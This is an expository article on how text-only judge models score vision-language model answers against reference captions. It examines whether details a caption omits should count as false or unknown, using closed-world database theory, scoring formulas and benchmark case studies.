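# Whether text judges treat details missing from an image caption as false or as unknown

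## How a text-only judge scores an answer about an image it cannot see

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary sentences. When there are thousands of answers to check against their images, developers usually give the work to another model. Often that model is a text-only judge, a language model that scores the answer without seeing the image. It is given a reference caption instead, which is a description of the image written by a person or another model. Its scores may be used to rank models on a benchmark or as the reward for training a model.

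Captions omit details, so an answer can mention something that the caption neither supports nor contradicts. The detail may be a correct observation or an invention, and the judge cannot tell which from the caption alone. It can treat the detail as false or as unknown, and if unknown, it can still give credit or withhold it.

### From image to score

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the vision-language model LLaVA, used an early form of this procedure. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, received only text: a question, a description of the image and two answers. One answer came from the model under test, which had seen the image, and the other came from text-only GPT-4, which had worked from the description. The judge rated both answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, gave each an overall score from 1 to 10, and explained its ratings. One of the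 two test sets had 24 images and 60 questions, with long, hand-curated descriptions.

A single overall score doesn't show which part of an answer earned or lost points, so many later pipelines judge each claim separately. Like LLaVA's, they start with a caption. Whoever writes the caption usually doesn't know what the answer will assert, so they can't make sure to cover it. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) deliberately withholds the claim from the captioner, a method it calls "blind captioning". A vision model describes a video frame, and a separate text model judges whether the description supports the claim.

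Next, the model under test looks at the image and answers the question, and a language model splits the answer into claims, or individual checkable statements. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), the judge extracts only claims that make a single factual assertion, are easy for it to check, and are not matters of taste or style. "There are four labradoodle puppies" contains at least two claims, one about the number and one about the breed. A caption can easily include enough information to check one of them but not the other.

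The judge then compares each claim with the caption. The caption may support the claim, contradict it, or do neither, which leaves the claim unmentioned. When the evidence is text, the pipeline in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict* requires the judge to cite the span that supports a claim, which makes it harder to pass a claim just because it sounds plausible. Support has to include what the caption implies as well as what it states. For example, a caption that mentions four puppies supports "there are animals" even if it never uses the word "animals".

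A judge can also compare in the other direction, checking whether the answer mentions what is in the caption. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a judge that receives one object known to be in the image, such as a stain or an arch, and decides whether a model's description mentions it. A "no" means that the description omits the object, not that it says anything false. The paper warns against using this judge to measure hallucination (a claim that is false of the image), because longer descriptions mention more objects and so would look more truthful. The diagnostic prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) separates the two directions by sorting differences between a description and its reference into contradictions, extra information and missing facts. Missing facts count as omissions, never as hallucinations. The class that causes trouble for a text-only judge is extra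 information, meaning details in the description that the reference lacks.

Last, the pipeline turns the verdicts into a number, commonly the share of claims that passed.

### The four puppies

*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A model is asked how many puppies are in a photograph of four, and it answers that there are four labradoodle puppies. The reference caption reads "A photo of four puppies placed on a light blue rug." The judge replies that four is correct but that the breed "is not specified", and gives the answer 1 out of 5.

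The puppies are labradoodles, as a longer description of the same photograph confirms. The answer was correct in both its claims, and it lost four points for the one that the short caption happened to omit. Prabhu and colleagues drew this exchange as an illustration, to motivate PROVE, a benchmark they built around much fuller descriptions, so it is no evidence of how often judges behave this way. It is a convenient specimen all the same, and three invented variants make it more useful:

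- "There are five puppies." The caption contradicts this, provided that "four" means exactly four, as it normally does in a caption.
- "One wears a red collar." The caption has nothing about collars. Suppose that one puppy does wear one.
- "A cat sits behind them." The caption has nothing about cats either. Suppose that there is no cat.

The collar and the cat stand in exactly the same relation to the caption. Only the photograph separates them.

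### Why developers leave the image out

The first reason for hiding the image from the judge was to save money. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) scored answers about videos from captions for under $20. They paid $1.50 per million tokens, when labelling with the image-reading model GPT-4V cost $30 per million. A caption can also be reused, so a cheap text model can score any number of answers about the same image.

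The second reason is that language models were, and in some respects still are, better at judging text than vision-language models are at judging text and images together. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (Dai, Sun et al., 2025) relied on this strength when it gave captions to text-only reward models. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) reports that text-only judging was more accurate than judging by vision-language models and produced fewer hallucinations, and that a user study of 1,000 cases found no misclassifications.

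That last figure should be applied to captions with care. The judge in *VisionThink* compared the model's answer with a reference answer to the same question, and Yang and colleagues removed open-ended tasks without a unique answer, such as image description, from their large training set. Someone writing a reference answer knows the question, while someone writing a caption has to guess which details will matter. A text judge can therefore be nearly perfect at deciding whether "47%" matches "47" and still have no basis for judging an answer that names a dog's breed when the caption omits it.

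Judges that receive the image have also been disappointing. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) had six vision-language models choose the better of two answers about an image, first with the image and then without it, and measured how often they agreed with human annotators. On the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with the humans 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it. On a harder benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.12% and 57.92%. The largest loss for any model on either benchmark was about four points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did a point better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image. These models are now old, and neither condition included a caption, so the result doesn't show that captions work. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a judge with access to the image will use it.

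*Catching Hallucinated Citations* gives another reason to caption the frame without seeing the claim. In an earlier version of its pipeline, the verifying model saw the frame and the claim together and tended to agree with the claim, whatever it was. Captioning the frame blind removed that tendency, because a model cannot fit its description to a claim it has not read. The drawback, as noted above, is that the description may well not cover the claim.

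### Two ways to read what a caption omits

The same problem arises in databases. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked what a system should answer when its records neither prove nor refute a statement, and named two policies. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats a simple positive statement as false if it cannot prove it. Under the open-world assumption, it treats only what follows from the records as known and leaves everything else open.

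His first example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If it has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, a traveller rightly concludes that the flight does not connect them. His second example has four teachers, a to d, and a table showing who teaches which student. Only a and b are listed for student B. The intuitive answer to who does not teach B is c and d, which is also the answer under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, meaning only that the table does not prove that any of the four doesn't teach B.

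To carry this over to captions, let C be the caption together with any common knowledge the judge brings to it, and let p be a simple positive claim, such as "a cat sits behind the puppies". Write C ⊢ p for "p follows from C", C ⊬ p for "p does not follow from C", and ¬p for "p is false". The two readings are then:

- Closed-world reading: if C ⊬ p, conclude ¬p.
- Open-world reading: p is true if C ⊢ p, false if C ⊢ ¬p, and undetermined if C proves neither.

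A closed-world judge in effect adds to the caption C the denial of every positive claim that cannot be proved from C: no cat, no collar, no ball, no hand reaching into the frame. Reiter left such denials implicit for a practical reason, since negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones and nobody could write them all down. The same is true of photographs. Caption writers list what is there and hardly ever what is not, so the closed-world reading is understandable. Imielinski (1999), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a review of Reiter's paper, calls the two assumptions equally reasonable ways of interpreting a database.

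Whether it is reasonable to treat missing details as false or as unknown depends on how complete the source is. According to Reiter, leaving negative facts implicit presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline can have that knowledge of its flights because it decides which ones exist and has every reason to record them all. A caption writer does not come close to recording everything in an image. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that even their own much longer descriptions are incomplete, and they accept a claim if either the description or the image supports it.

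Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can make consistent information contradictory. Suppose a database contains only the statement "A or B". It proves neither A nor B, so the assumption adds both "not A" and "not B", and the three statements cannot all be true. A list of positive facts never causes this. Reiter also gives a broader condition under which a consistent database stays consistent, which is that no clause offers a choice between two positive statements. But common knowledge about images contains many such choices.

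A closed-world judge, which treats anything the caption omits as false, would have to deny that the four puppies are labradoodles, poodles, beagles or any other breed, and also that they are mongrels, because the short caption establishes none of these. Ordinary knowledge contradicts this, since every puppy is either some breed or a mongrel. The same problem arises for other attributes that must take some value, such as colour, material or brand. The closed-world reading is coherent for extra objects such as the cat or the collar, because a photograph can lack them, though it may still be mistaken. One of LLaVA's hand-curated descriptions lists a small cup of yogurt in a refrigerator and marks its brand and flavour as unknown. The cup has a brand, and not knowing which one is no reason to deny every possibility.

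### Refusing credit without calling a claim false

The judge's reading of the caption determines whether it treats an unmentioned claim as false or unknown. How many points the claim gets depends on the scoring rule, which can vary independently of the reading. Strict scoring gives unmentioned claims no credit, while lenient scoring gives them full credit. Both give full credit to claims the caption supports and none to claims it contradicts.

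A closed-world judge naturally scores strictly, because it treats a claim the caption doesn't mention as false. An open-world judge can also score strictly: it can treat the breed as undetermined and still refuse the point because the answer lacks supporting evidence. Editors who check quotations similarly remove one they can't trace, even if nobody has shown it to be fabricated. Lenient scoring instead accepts a claim unless there is evidence against it.

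Like the editors, the judge in the puppy illustration treated a missing detail as unknown. It objected that the breed is "not specified", which is true of the caption. Prabhu and colleagues compare this with a real case from the benchmark MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 judged an answer using a list of object labels that included four persons. A model had been asked how many people were visible and had answered four, two adults and two children. GPT-4 accepted the number but declared the adults and children false. Both answers got 1 out of 5, so the scores don't show that one judge withheld belief while the other made a false claim about the picture.

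The difference between false and unknown matters when somebody reuses the verdicts. A count of hallucinations that includes every claim the judge called "unsupported" will include details the caption merely omitted, such as the labradoodles. The definition of hallucination can add to the confusion. Prabhu and colleagues define hallucinations more broadly than usual, as plausible but incorrect answers that are inconsistent with the visual context or unverifiable against it. When a short caption replaces that context, many true statements become unverifiable.

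The reading also changes the score for denials. If a caption mentions neither a cat nor a giraffe, a closed-world judge should give credit for "there is no cat" and "there is no giraffe", because it treats anything the caption omits as absent. A strict open-world judge gives no credit for either claim, because the caption doesn't support them.

Many judges must answer yes or no, so they cannot mark a claim as undetermined. How much harm this does depends on the wording of the question. If the judge must decide whether the caption supports the claim about the breed, "no" is correct whether missing details are treated as false or as unknown, and an error arises only if someone later reads "no" as "false". But if the question is whether the claim is true, an open-world judge, which treats missing details as unknown, has to choose yes or no when the caption justifies neither.

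*Catching Hallucinated Citations* shows how much a judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its prompt. Its judge, a language model with three billion parameters, had to answer yes or no to whether a description supported a claim. It rejected all 40 test claims when told to be strict, and none of them when told to tolerate paraphrase. Under the strict prompt, the judge did more than treat missing details as false. It also rejected claims that matched the caption almost word for word, including one that said "squirrel" where the caption said "squirrel character". The result is weak evidence about larger judges. But the captions and claims were the same under both prompts, and if a benchmark published only its final score, readers couldn't tell how much that score depended on the prompt.

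### Which errors each rule makes

A claim is either true or false of the image, and the caption either supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, which gives six combinations. The table assumes that the judge compares the claim with the caption correctly, so every error comes from the caption or the scoring rule.

| The caption | The claim is true of the image | The claim is false of the image |
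|---|---|---|
| supports the claim | "There are four puppies." Strict and lenient scoring both give credit, correctly. | "The rug is light blue", if the rug is really grey and the caption is mistaken. Both give credit, wrongly. |
| contradicts the claim | "The rug is grey", with the same mistaken caption. Both refuse credit, wrongly. | "There are five puppies." Both refuse credit, correctly. |
| leaves the claim unmentioned | "They are labradoodles"; "one wears a red collar." Strict scoring refuses credit, wrongly. Lenient scoring gives it, correctly. | "A cat sits behind them." Strict scoring refuses credit, correctly. Lenient scoring gives it, wrongly. |

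Mistaken captions affect both rules equally. The rules differ only in the bottom row, where strict scoring always gets the left-hand cell wrong and lenient scoring always gets the right-hand cell wrong. When either rule is correct about an unmentioned claim, it is correct by luck. Strict scoring, for example, rejects both the cat and the collar because the caption mentions neither.

*Omni-Captioner* (2025), a study of detailed descriptions of video and audio, reports the problem in the bottom row in its own evaluation. Its benchmark can penalise a model for getting a detail wrong when the reference covers that detail. According to the study, content unrelated to the input is much harder to measure, because some details that look invented are in the recording and missing only from the reference.

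Strict and lenient scoring can give the same answer very different scores. Suppose a model answers, "Four labradoodle puppies lie on a light blue rug; one wears a red collar, and a cat sits behind them." This answer makes five claims, about the number, breed, rug, collar and cat, and four of them are true. The caption correctly gives the number and describes the rug, but omits the breed, collar and cat. Strict scoring credits only the number and the rug, giving 2 out of 5. Lenient scoring gives 5 out of 5 because the caption contradicts none of the claims. If the model had said "five" instead of "four", only three claims would be true, the strict score would be 1 and the lenient score would be 4.

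In both versions the true figure lies between the two scores, and this holds generally as long as the caption contains no errors and the judge compares correctly. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict* happens to define the two quantities needed to see why. One is the share of claims that the judge labels supported, call it S. The other is the share it labels contradicted, call it R. Claims that the judge labels unknown stay in the denominator of both. S is therefore the strict score, and 1 − R is the lenient score. The gap between them, U = 1 − R − S, is the share of claims that the caption leaves unmentioned. If a fraction q of those unmentioned claims is true, then

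true share of claims = S + qU.

For the first puppy answer, S is 2/5, U is 3/5 and q is 2/3, so S + qU gives the correct score of 4/5. Strict scoring amounts to setting q to 0, and lenient scoring to setting it to 1. The choice hardly matters when a caption covers nearly everything an answer asserts, because U is small. But when captions are short and answers are long, U can take up most of the scale. If two models' ranges from S to 1 − R overlap, their ranking may then depend on the scoring rule, and a judge can't tell from the text which ranking is right.

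If wrongly rejecting a true claim is as bad as wrongly accepting a false one, strict scoring produces less total error when q is below one half, and lenient scoring does when q is above it. But q probably varies with the kind of detail. Someone captioning a photo of four puppies and a cat will probably mention the cat, but may well leave out a collar.

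## When a caption's silence is evidence that a detail is absent

The closed-world and open-world readings each suit only some of the details missing from a caption. How much an omission proves depends on how often captions mention details of that kind. The caption of the four puppies is close to complete for other animals, so the fact that it doesn't mention a cat is good evidence that there was no cat. It is very incomplete for what the puppies are wearing, so the lack of any mention of a collar is hardly any evidence that there was no collar. What to conclude from an omission also depends on how often the model under test gets such details right.

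### Complete for some things, open for the rest

Reiter's closed-world assumption applies to a whole database. Motro, in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (1986), objected that this is often unrealistic and proposed declaring particular parts of a database complete. Motro's example is a music database with one table of recordings and another of composers. The recordings table can cover every recording currently available, so if a search finds nothing, the system can report that no such recording is available. The composers table can't cover every composer who ever lived, since many were unknown outside their own small circles, so a composer missing from it may still have existed.

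The complete part can also be smaller than a table. If a database has every recording on the CBS label but only some of the others, it can give a complete list of CBS recordings of Beethoven's Ninth. Its list of opera recordings would be complete only for operas on CBS. Levy (1996), in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, studied the general question of when an answer is complete even though the database is not. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* credits Motro and Levy, among others, with developing "local" forms of the closed-world assumption.

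*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey, calls the open-world and closed-world assumptions "extreme stances". Under the open-world assumption, a system that stores only positive facts can never answer "no", and under the closed-world assumption it answers "no" far too often. The survey uses recall to describe the cases in between. Recall is the number of facts of some kind that a source contains, divided by the number that exist. In the survey's example, a small database lists two of Marie Curie's 37 awards, a recall of about 5%. It also lists her birthplace, and since a person has only one, its recall for birthplace is 100%. A caption's mention rate is a similar quantity, averaged over many images.

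A database's maintainer can declare part of it complete. Captions rarely include such a declaration, but some of their wording has the same effect. "Four puppies" gives a total, so the caption is complete for puppies and a fifth one contradicts it. "A light blue rug" gives the rug's colour, which rules out red, just as one birthplace rules out others. Razniewski and colleagues describe a bolder rule, the partial completeness assumption, under which a source that gives at least one value for a property is assumed to give them all. They report that the rule often holds in knowledge bases, but it would be risky for captions, because a caption that mentions a puppy's red collar doesn't establish that the puppy has no name tag.

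These rules apply only when the caption touches on the subject. A judge has to know which details captions usually include to treat the unmentioned cat differently from the unmentioned collar.

### The chance that an unmentioned claim is true

Take one kind of claim, such as claims that a photograph contains some large animal. Let p be the share of these claims that are true when the model under test makes them, and let r be the mention rate, the probability that a caption states a detail of this kind when it is there. Assume for now that captions never state details that are absent and never deny them either. Every false claim then goes unmentioned, and a true claim goes unmentioned with probability 1 − r. Out of all the claims of this kind, a share p(1 − r) is true and unmentioned, and a share 1 − p is false and unmentioned. The chance that an unmentioned claim is true is therefore

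q = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

This is the q of the earlier formula S + qU, now worked out for one kind of detail at a time.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 claims about giraffes and 100 about collars, and 80 of each are true, so p is 0.8 for both. Captions mention 95% of the real giraffes and 10% of the real collars. They therefore confirm 76 of the 80 true giraffe claims, leaving 4 true claims among the 24 unconfirmed ones, so q is about 0.17. They confirm only 8 of the 80 true collar claims, leaving 72 true claims among 92, so q is about 0.78. Although the model is equally reliable about both, a giraffe claim that the caption doesn't confirm is probably false, while an unconfirmed collar claim is probably true.

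The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. A caption's silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1 − r. The odds start at 4 to 1 for both the giraffe and the collar. Multiplying by 0.05 lowers the giraffe's odds to 1 to 5, while multiplying by 0.9 lowers the collar's only to 3.6 to 1.

Strict and lenient scoring make equally many errors on unmentioned claims when q is one half, which happens when p(1 − r) = 1 − p. Solving for r gives the break-even mention rate:

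r* = (2p − 1) / p.

With p = 0.8, strict and lenient scoring make equally many errors when captions mention 75% of the details of some kind. Strict scoring makes fewer errors if captions mention more than that, and lenient scoring makes fewer if they mention less. This again treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The errors in the invented example are as follows.

| Rule for unmentioned claims | Errors on giraffes | Errors on collars | Total |
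|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for both | 4 true claims rejected | 72 true claims rejected | 76 |
| Lenient for both | 20 false claims accepted | 20 false claims accepted | 40 |
| Strict for giraffes, lenient for collars | 4 true claims rejected | 20 false claims accepted | 24 |

The mixed rule treats the caption as locally complete, so an unmentioned giraffe counts as absent and an unmentioned collar counts as unknown. It makes fewer errors than either uniform rule but still credits 20 collars that don't exist. A rule based only on the kind of detail can't distinguish the real collars from the invented ones, because both are the same kind.

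### How the assumptions hold up

The example assumed that the model is equally reliable on giraffes and collars, which is unlikely because a giraffe is large and hard to mistake for anything else. If the model were right about giraffes 99% of the time, the odds that an unmentioned giraffe was real would be 99 × 0.05, or about 5 to 1, and a judge should suspect an omission in the caption before an error by the model. If the model were right about collars only 40% of the time, an unmentioned collar would have a 37.5% chance of being real, and strict scoring would be the better rule even though captions seldom mention collars. The mention rate alone is therefore not enough to justify either strict or lenient scoring.

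The break-even rate rises with p, from 0.33 when p is 0.6 to about 0.95 when p is 0.95. When p is one half or less, strict scoring is at least as good at any mention rate. So as models become more reliable, captions must be more complete before an omission justifies rejecting a detail, and a strict rule that suited an early model may be wrong for its successor.

There is also reason to think p and r are low for the same kinds of detail. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models are poor at counting, spatial relations, negation and before-and-after reasoning because the captions they learn from seldom include these things. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 48.9% on the paper's counting test. If the counts it volunteers were no more accurate, strict scoring would be right for counts even if captions never gave any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an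 old model by now, got 92.3%, which would put the break-even rate at about 0.92. These scores are only rough guides to p, because the test requires a number, while p concerns counts that a model volunteers.

The assumption that captions never contradict a false claim fails for properties that must take some value. Let c be the chance that the caption contradicts a false claim of the given kind. Then

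q = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A captioner who names the puppies' breed will name the actual one, which supports the model's claim if it is right and contradicts it if it is wrong. So c is about equal to r, the two factors cancel, and q equals p. Silence about the breed therefore leaves the claim as probable as it was before, and would do so even if 95% of captions named the breed, because a captioner who doesn't care about breeds leaves the breed out whichever it is. Silence about a giraffe does count against a claim that there is one, since a captioner who sees no giraffe won't mention one.

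A caption's silence about a detail can even be evidence for a claim. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compare a photograph of a yellow Vespa, which people described as yellow, with one of yellow bananas, whose colour they left out. People tend to omit what is typical of an object. If a caption mentions bananas without a colour, they are probably yellow, because the writer would have been more likely to mention the colour if they were green. In the formula, c is then higher than r and q is higher than p. A strict judge that rejects "the bananas are yellow" because the caption gives no colour is treating evidence for the claim as evidence against it.

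Captions also state details that aren't in the image. Kamath and colleagues searched the training text of LLaVA-1.5, much of it written by GPT-4, for words that express number. They found such words in 12.4% of entries and estimated from a manual check that only 6.0% of entries contained a real count of something visible. Some of the difference comes from words used in another sense, but many of the false hits for counts and positions were mistakes, such as "left of" for something on the right. Such mistakes mislead both scoring rules in the same way, so they matter little to the choice between them.

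### How often captions mention what is there

The formula requires mention rates, but there are few direct measurements of them. In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg and colleagues (2012) used what people describe as a proxy for what they find important. They studied three kinds of influence: composition, such as an object's size and location; the category of the object or scene; and context, meaning how likely an object is to have a given attribute or appear in a given scene.

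Misra and colleagues measured omissions in COCO, a dataset of photographs with five human captions each and separate labels for the objects in them. For 73 kinds of object, they counted how often an object was labeled but not mentioned in the captions. The kind omitted most often was mentioned about half the time it appeared. In many categories, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized, which fits Berg and colleagues' attention to size.

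That rate of one half counts a mention in any of the five captions, but a judge often has only one caption. If the five writers had chosen independently and with the same probability, the rate for a single caption would be about 0.13. If they had always agreed, it would be 0.5. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and anything in that range is far below the break-even rate of 0.75. But this is the worst of the 73 objects, all of which have common names. The measurement doesn't cover details like the stitching on a collar or the position of a paw, which are harder to mention.

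A single rate for each kind of object is also a crude average. Misra and colleagues give the example of two photographs that contain a bicycle, only one of which has a caption that mentions it. They trained a model to estimate separately, from the image, whether something is present and whether a person would mention it if it were. With one of their networks, combining the two estimates raised the precision of predicted caption words, averaged over 1,000 words, from 34.0% to 36.3%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that omissions follow patterns in the image. A text-only judge can't see those patterns, but the claim itself may help it estimate whether a captioner would have mentioned the detail. For example, a captioner could more easily leave out "a bicycle leans on a wall far in the background" than "a man rides a bicycle towards the camera".

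The captioner's instructions matter at least as much. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions, which came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5, the PixMo dataset and the researchers themselves. They then checked by hand which captions contained a count, a spatial relation, a negation or a reference to before or after. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each of these.

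| Instructions | Asked for | Counts | Spatial relations | Negations | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | none of the four | 23 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | counts, positions | 38 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo | counts, positions | 43 | 21 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues | all four | 39 | 14 | 52 | 44 |

These percentages are not mention rates, because some photographs may have had nothing worth counting. The figure for spatial relations is closer to a mention rate, because almost any photograph with two things in it has one beside, above or in front of the other. If 8% of captions contain any spatial relation, the mention rate for a particular one must on average be lower still. So when a caption written under COCO's instructions doesn't say that the cat is to the left of the dog, the omission is almost no evidence that the cat is somewhere else.

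Instructions to caption writers are the closest thing captions have to Motro's declarations of completeness, but they are weak. PixMo's instructions asked for objects "and their counts", but fewer than half of the captions contained a count. Asking for one kind of detail also did little to increase the others, apart from some extra negations under PixMo's instructions. When Kamath and colleagues made people write longer captions, the captions contained more of the kinds of detail people already tended to include, but no more of the rest. A long caption may therefore cover nearly all the objects in an image but include almost nothing about what is missing from the scene or what happened before.

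### Why silence about something striking means something

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how listeners learn more from a remark than its words state. He proposed that people in conversation follow certain maxims and expect others to follow them. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more.

The first half of the maxim explains why leaving out a giraffe counts as evidence. The captioner could see the photograph and was trying to be informative, and readers would want to know about a giraffe standing among the puppies, so if the caption doesn't mention one, there probably wasn't one. Leaving out a collar doesn't count, because of the second half of the maxim. Few readers need to know about the collar, and a captioner who mentioned every such detail would be tedious. Kamath and colleagues use the same maxim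 to explain why people write "a group of cats" when they could have counted six, and why nobody looking at a dog and a cat writes that there are no parrots.

People readily infer from a caption that details it doesn't mention are absent. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had workers reason about photographs from captions alone. They note that a worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can safely take the dog to be the most prominent thing in the picture and "very likely the only dog". The caption would also be true of a photograph with two dogs.

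Such conclusions are only probable. Razniewski and colleagues give the sentence "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school", from which most readers would gather that Curie had no other children. They also report an attempt to train a classifier to recognise when a text lists every item of some kind, such as all of a person's children. Across five relations, its F1 scores, which combine the share of complete lists it found with the share of its finds that were right, ranged from 45% to 75%. These texts were about people, and captions may be easier or harder, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine can tell from the wording alone when a list is complete.

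The argument from the giraffe also depends on what the captioner was trying to do. Kamath and colleagues point out that a person posting a photograph online is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report that 37 people are standing behind a field. That caption is informative for the writer's friends, but its failure to mention a mascot or a dog on the pitch is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Someone who has just adopted a cat may write about the cat and ignore the dog next to it. COCO's instructions prohibited captioners from describing what might have happened earlier or later, so the absence of such events from a caption is not evidence that they didn't happen.

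The argument also assumes that the caption's writer noticed the giraffe. A person looking at the photograph almost certainly would, but a model may miss it or mistake it for something else. A model's omission therefore has one more possible explanation, and a model that misses many things has a lower mention rate. Models also learn human habits of omission from their training text. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 1.4% of entries in LLaVA-1.5's training data contained a real negation and 0.6% a real reference to before or after. So a developer who replaces human captions with a model's has to measure mention rates again for that captioner and that prompt.

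### What happened when people saw the photographs

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, offers a rough test of whether unmentioned claims turn out to be true or false. Bowman and colleagues created its 570,152 sentence pairs to train models to reason about text. Most pairs began with a human caption from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs. Workers saw the caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true of the photograph, one definitely false, and one that might be true. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the third kind. The corpus labels these unmentioned claims "neutral".

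Vu and colleagues, in *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018), matched the sentence pairs with their original photographs and noted that a neutral sentence could be either true or false of its photograph. Taking the image into account, they judged about 31% of a sample of 171 neutral labels to be wrong, compared with about 1% of the labels for definitely true and definitely false sentences. The errors were therefore almost entirely in claims that the caption had left open.

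In *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), Do, Camburu and colleagues had workers relabel the neutral sentences in the validation and test sets while looking at the photographs. Three workers judged each sentence, and the researchers dropped the 5% or so on which all three disagreed. The workers judged 17% of the rest to be true of the photograph, 21% false, and about 62% still neutral. *e-ViL* (2021), which describes an updated version of the dataset, reports that 39% of the neutral labels changed. One of its examples pairs the caption "A man and woman getting married" with the sentence "A man and woman inside a church", but another caption of the same photograph mentions an open-air wedding.

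Of the sentences that the photograph settled, about 45% were true and 55% were false. A strict judge would have wrongly rejected the 17% that were true, and a lenient judge would have wrongly accepted the 21% that were false, so their error rates on this material would have been similar. The other 62% stayed neutral, since a photograph leaves questions open too. In one case the workers could see a man cooking but couldn't make out whether he was cooking dumplings. Do and colleagues also had trouble with emotions read from faces, with matters of taste, and with words like "crowded".

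The labels are noisy. When three of the researchers separately labelled the same 100 examples, all three agreed on only 54. After the relabelling, the researchers checked 150 of the formerly neutral sentences and disagreed with the workers on 18, mostly because the examples were ambiguous. The difference between 17% and 21% is too small to support a firm conclusion.

A larger problem is that the workers who wrote SNLI's neutral sentences had not seen the photographs and were asked to invent something that the caption left open. A vision-language model has seen the image and is usually trained to describe it, so its claims that the caption doesn't mention should be true much more often than a blind guess. A developer who used the 45% as an estimate of q for such a model would therefore probably reject too many claims. To get a usable figure, the developer would need to repeat the relabelling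 on the model's own unmentioned claims, separately for each kind of detail.

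## What judges are told about unmentioned details, and what they do

A developer who knows which omissions are informative still has to tell the judge, usually in the prompt, which describes the judge's task. Some developers tell the judge to count claims the caption doesn't mention as errors, and some tell it to excuse them. Others give no rule and leave the decision to the judge.

### Prompts that count unmentioned claims as errors

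The case in which GPT-4 accepted that there were four people but called it false that they were two adults and two children came from MMHal-Bench. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built this benchmark in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. It has 96 questions about images, designed to make an early LLaVA model hallucinate. GPT-4's public interface took only text at the time, so in place of each image the judge received a list of category names from the image dataset OpenImages, such as "Tree, Plant, Panda, Animal", and a human-written answer to the question. This is less information than many captions give, because the list has no colours, positions or actions, and the human answer may cover only what the question asked.

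The prompt defines a hallucination as information "not present or implied in the image". GPT-4 had only the list and the human answer, not the image, so a detail missing from both would have appeared to fit this definition even if the image showed it. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 6, a hallucination lowers a very informative answer's score from 5 or 6 to 2.

The prompt also includes five worked examples, one of which directly teaches the closed-world reading. The human answer describes a dog lying under a yellow umbrella on a beach, with a rope, a few people and a clear sky. The model's answer adds that the dog is brown and near the water. The example's analysis calls the second claim false because "there is no water in the image". Its writer had presumably looked at the photograph and may well be right, but the text given to the judge doesn't rule out water, and a beach makes it rather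 likely. GPT-4 can only learn from this example that a missing detail is false. The analysis doesn't comment on the dog's colour, which is also missing from the text.

Other parts of the prompt encourage the judge to accept details missing from the human answer. Another example praises a long answer about a smokestack for naming pollutants that the human answer omits, since a reader can infer them from the smoke. Near the end, Sun and colleagues warn that the human answer may not be "completely comprehensive" and ask the judge to be "a bit more cautious". They don't say how this caution applies to the brown dog.

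Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether answers from two models contained a hallucination. That is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's. If people found about as many, a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with them about 72% of the time. The 94% also measures agreement about whole answers, so if an answer contains one real error, the judge's verdict is right even when it also objects to three correct details. Questions chosen to provoke errors also lower the share of claims that are true, and strict scoring does best when that share is low.

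The video benchmark DREAM-1K is strict in a more deliberate way. For *Tarsier*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 clips averaging about nine seconds and had people describe each in about 59 words. In their scoring method, AutoDQ, ChatGPT extracts up to ten events each from the model's description and the human one, then labels each of the model's events as entailed by the human description, contradicted by it or neutral. ChatGPT can therefore treat an unmentioned event as unknown rather than false, but precision is the share of the model's events that the human description entails, so a neutral event gets no more credit than a contradicted one.

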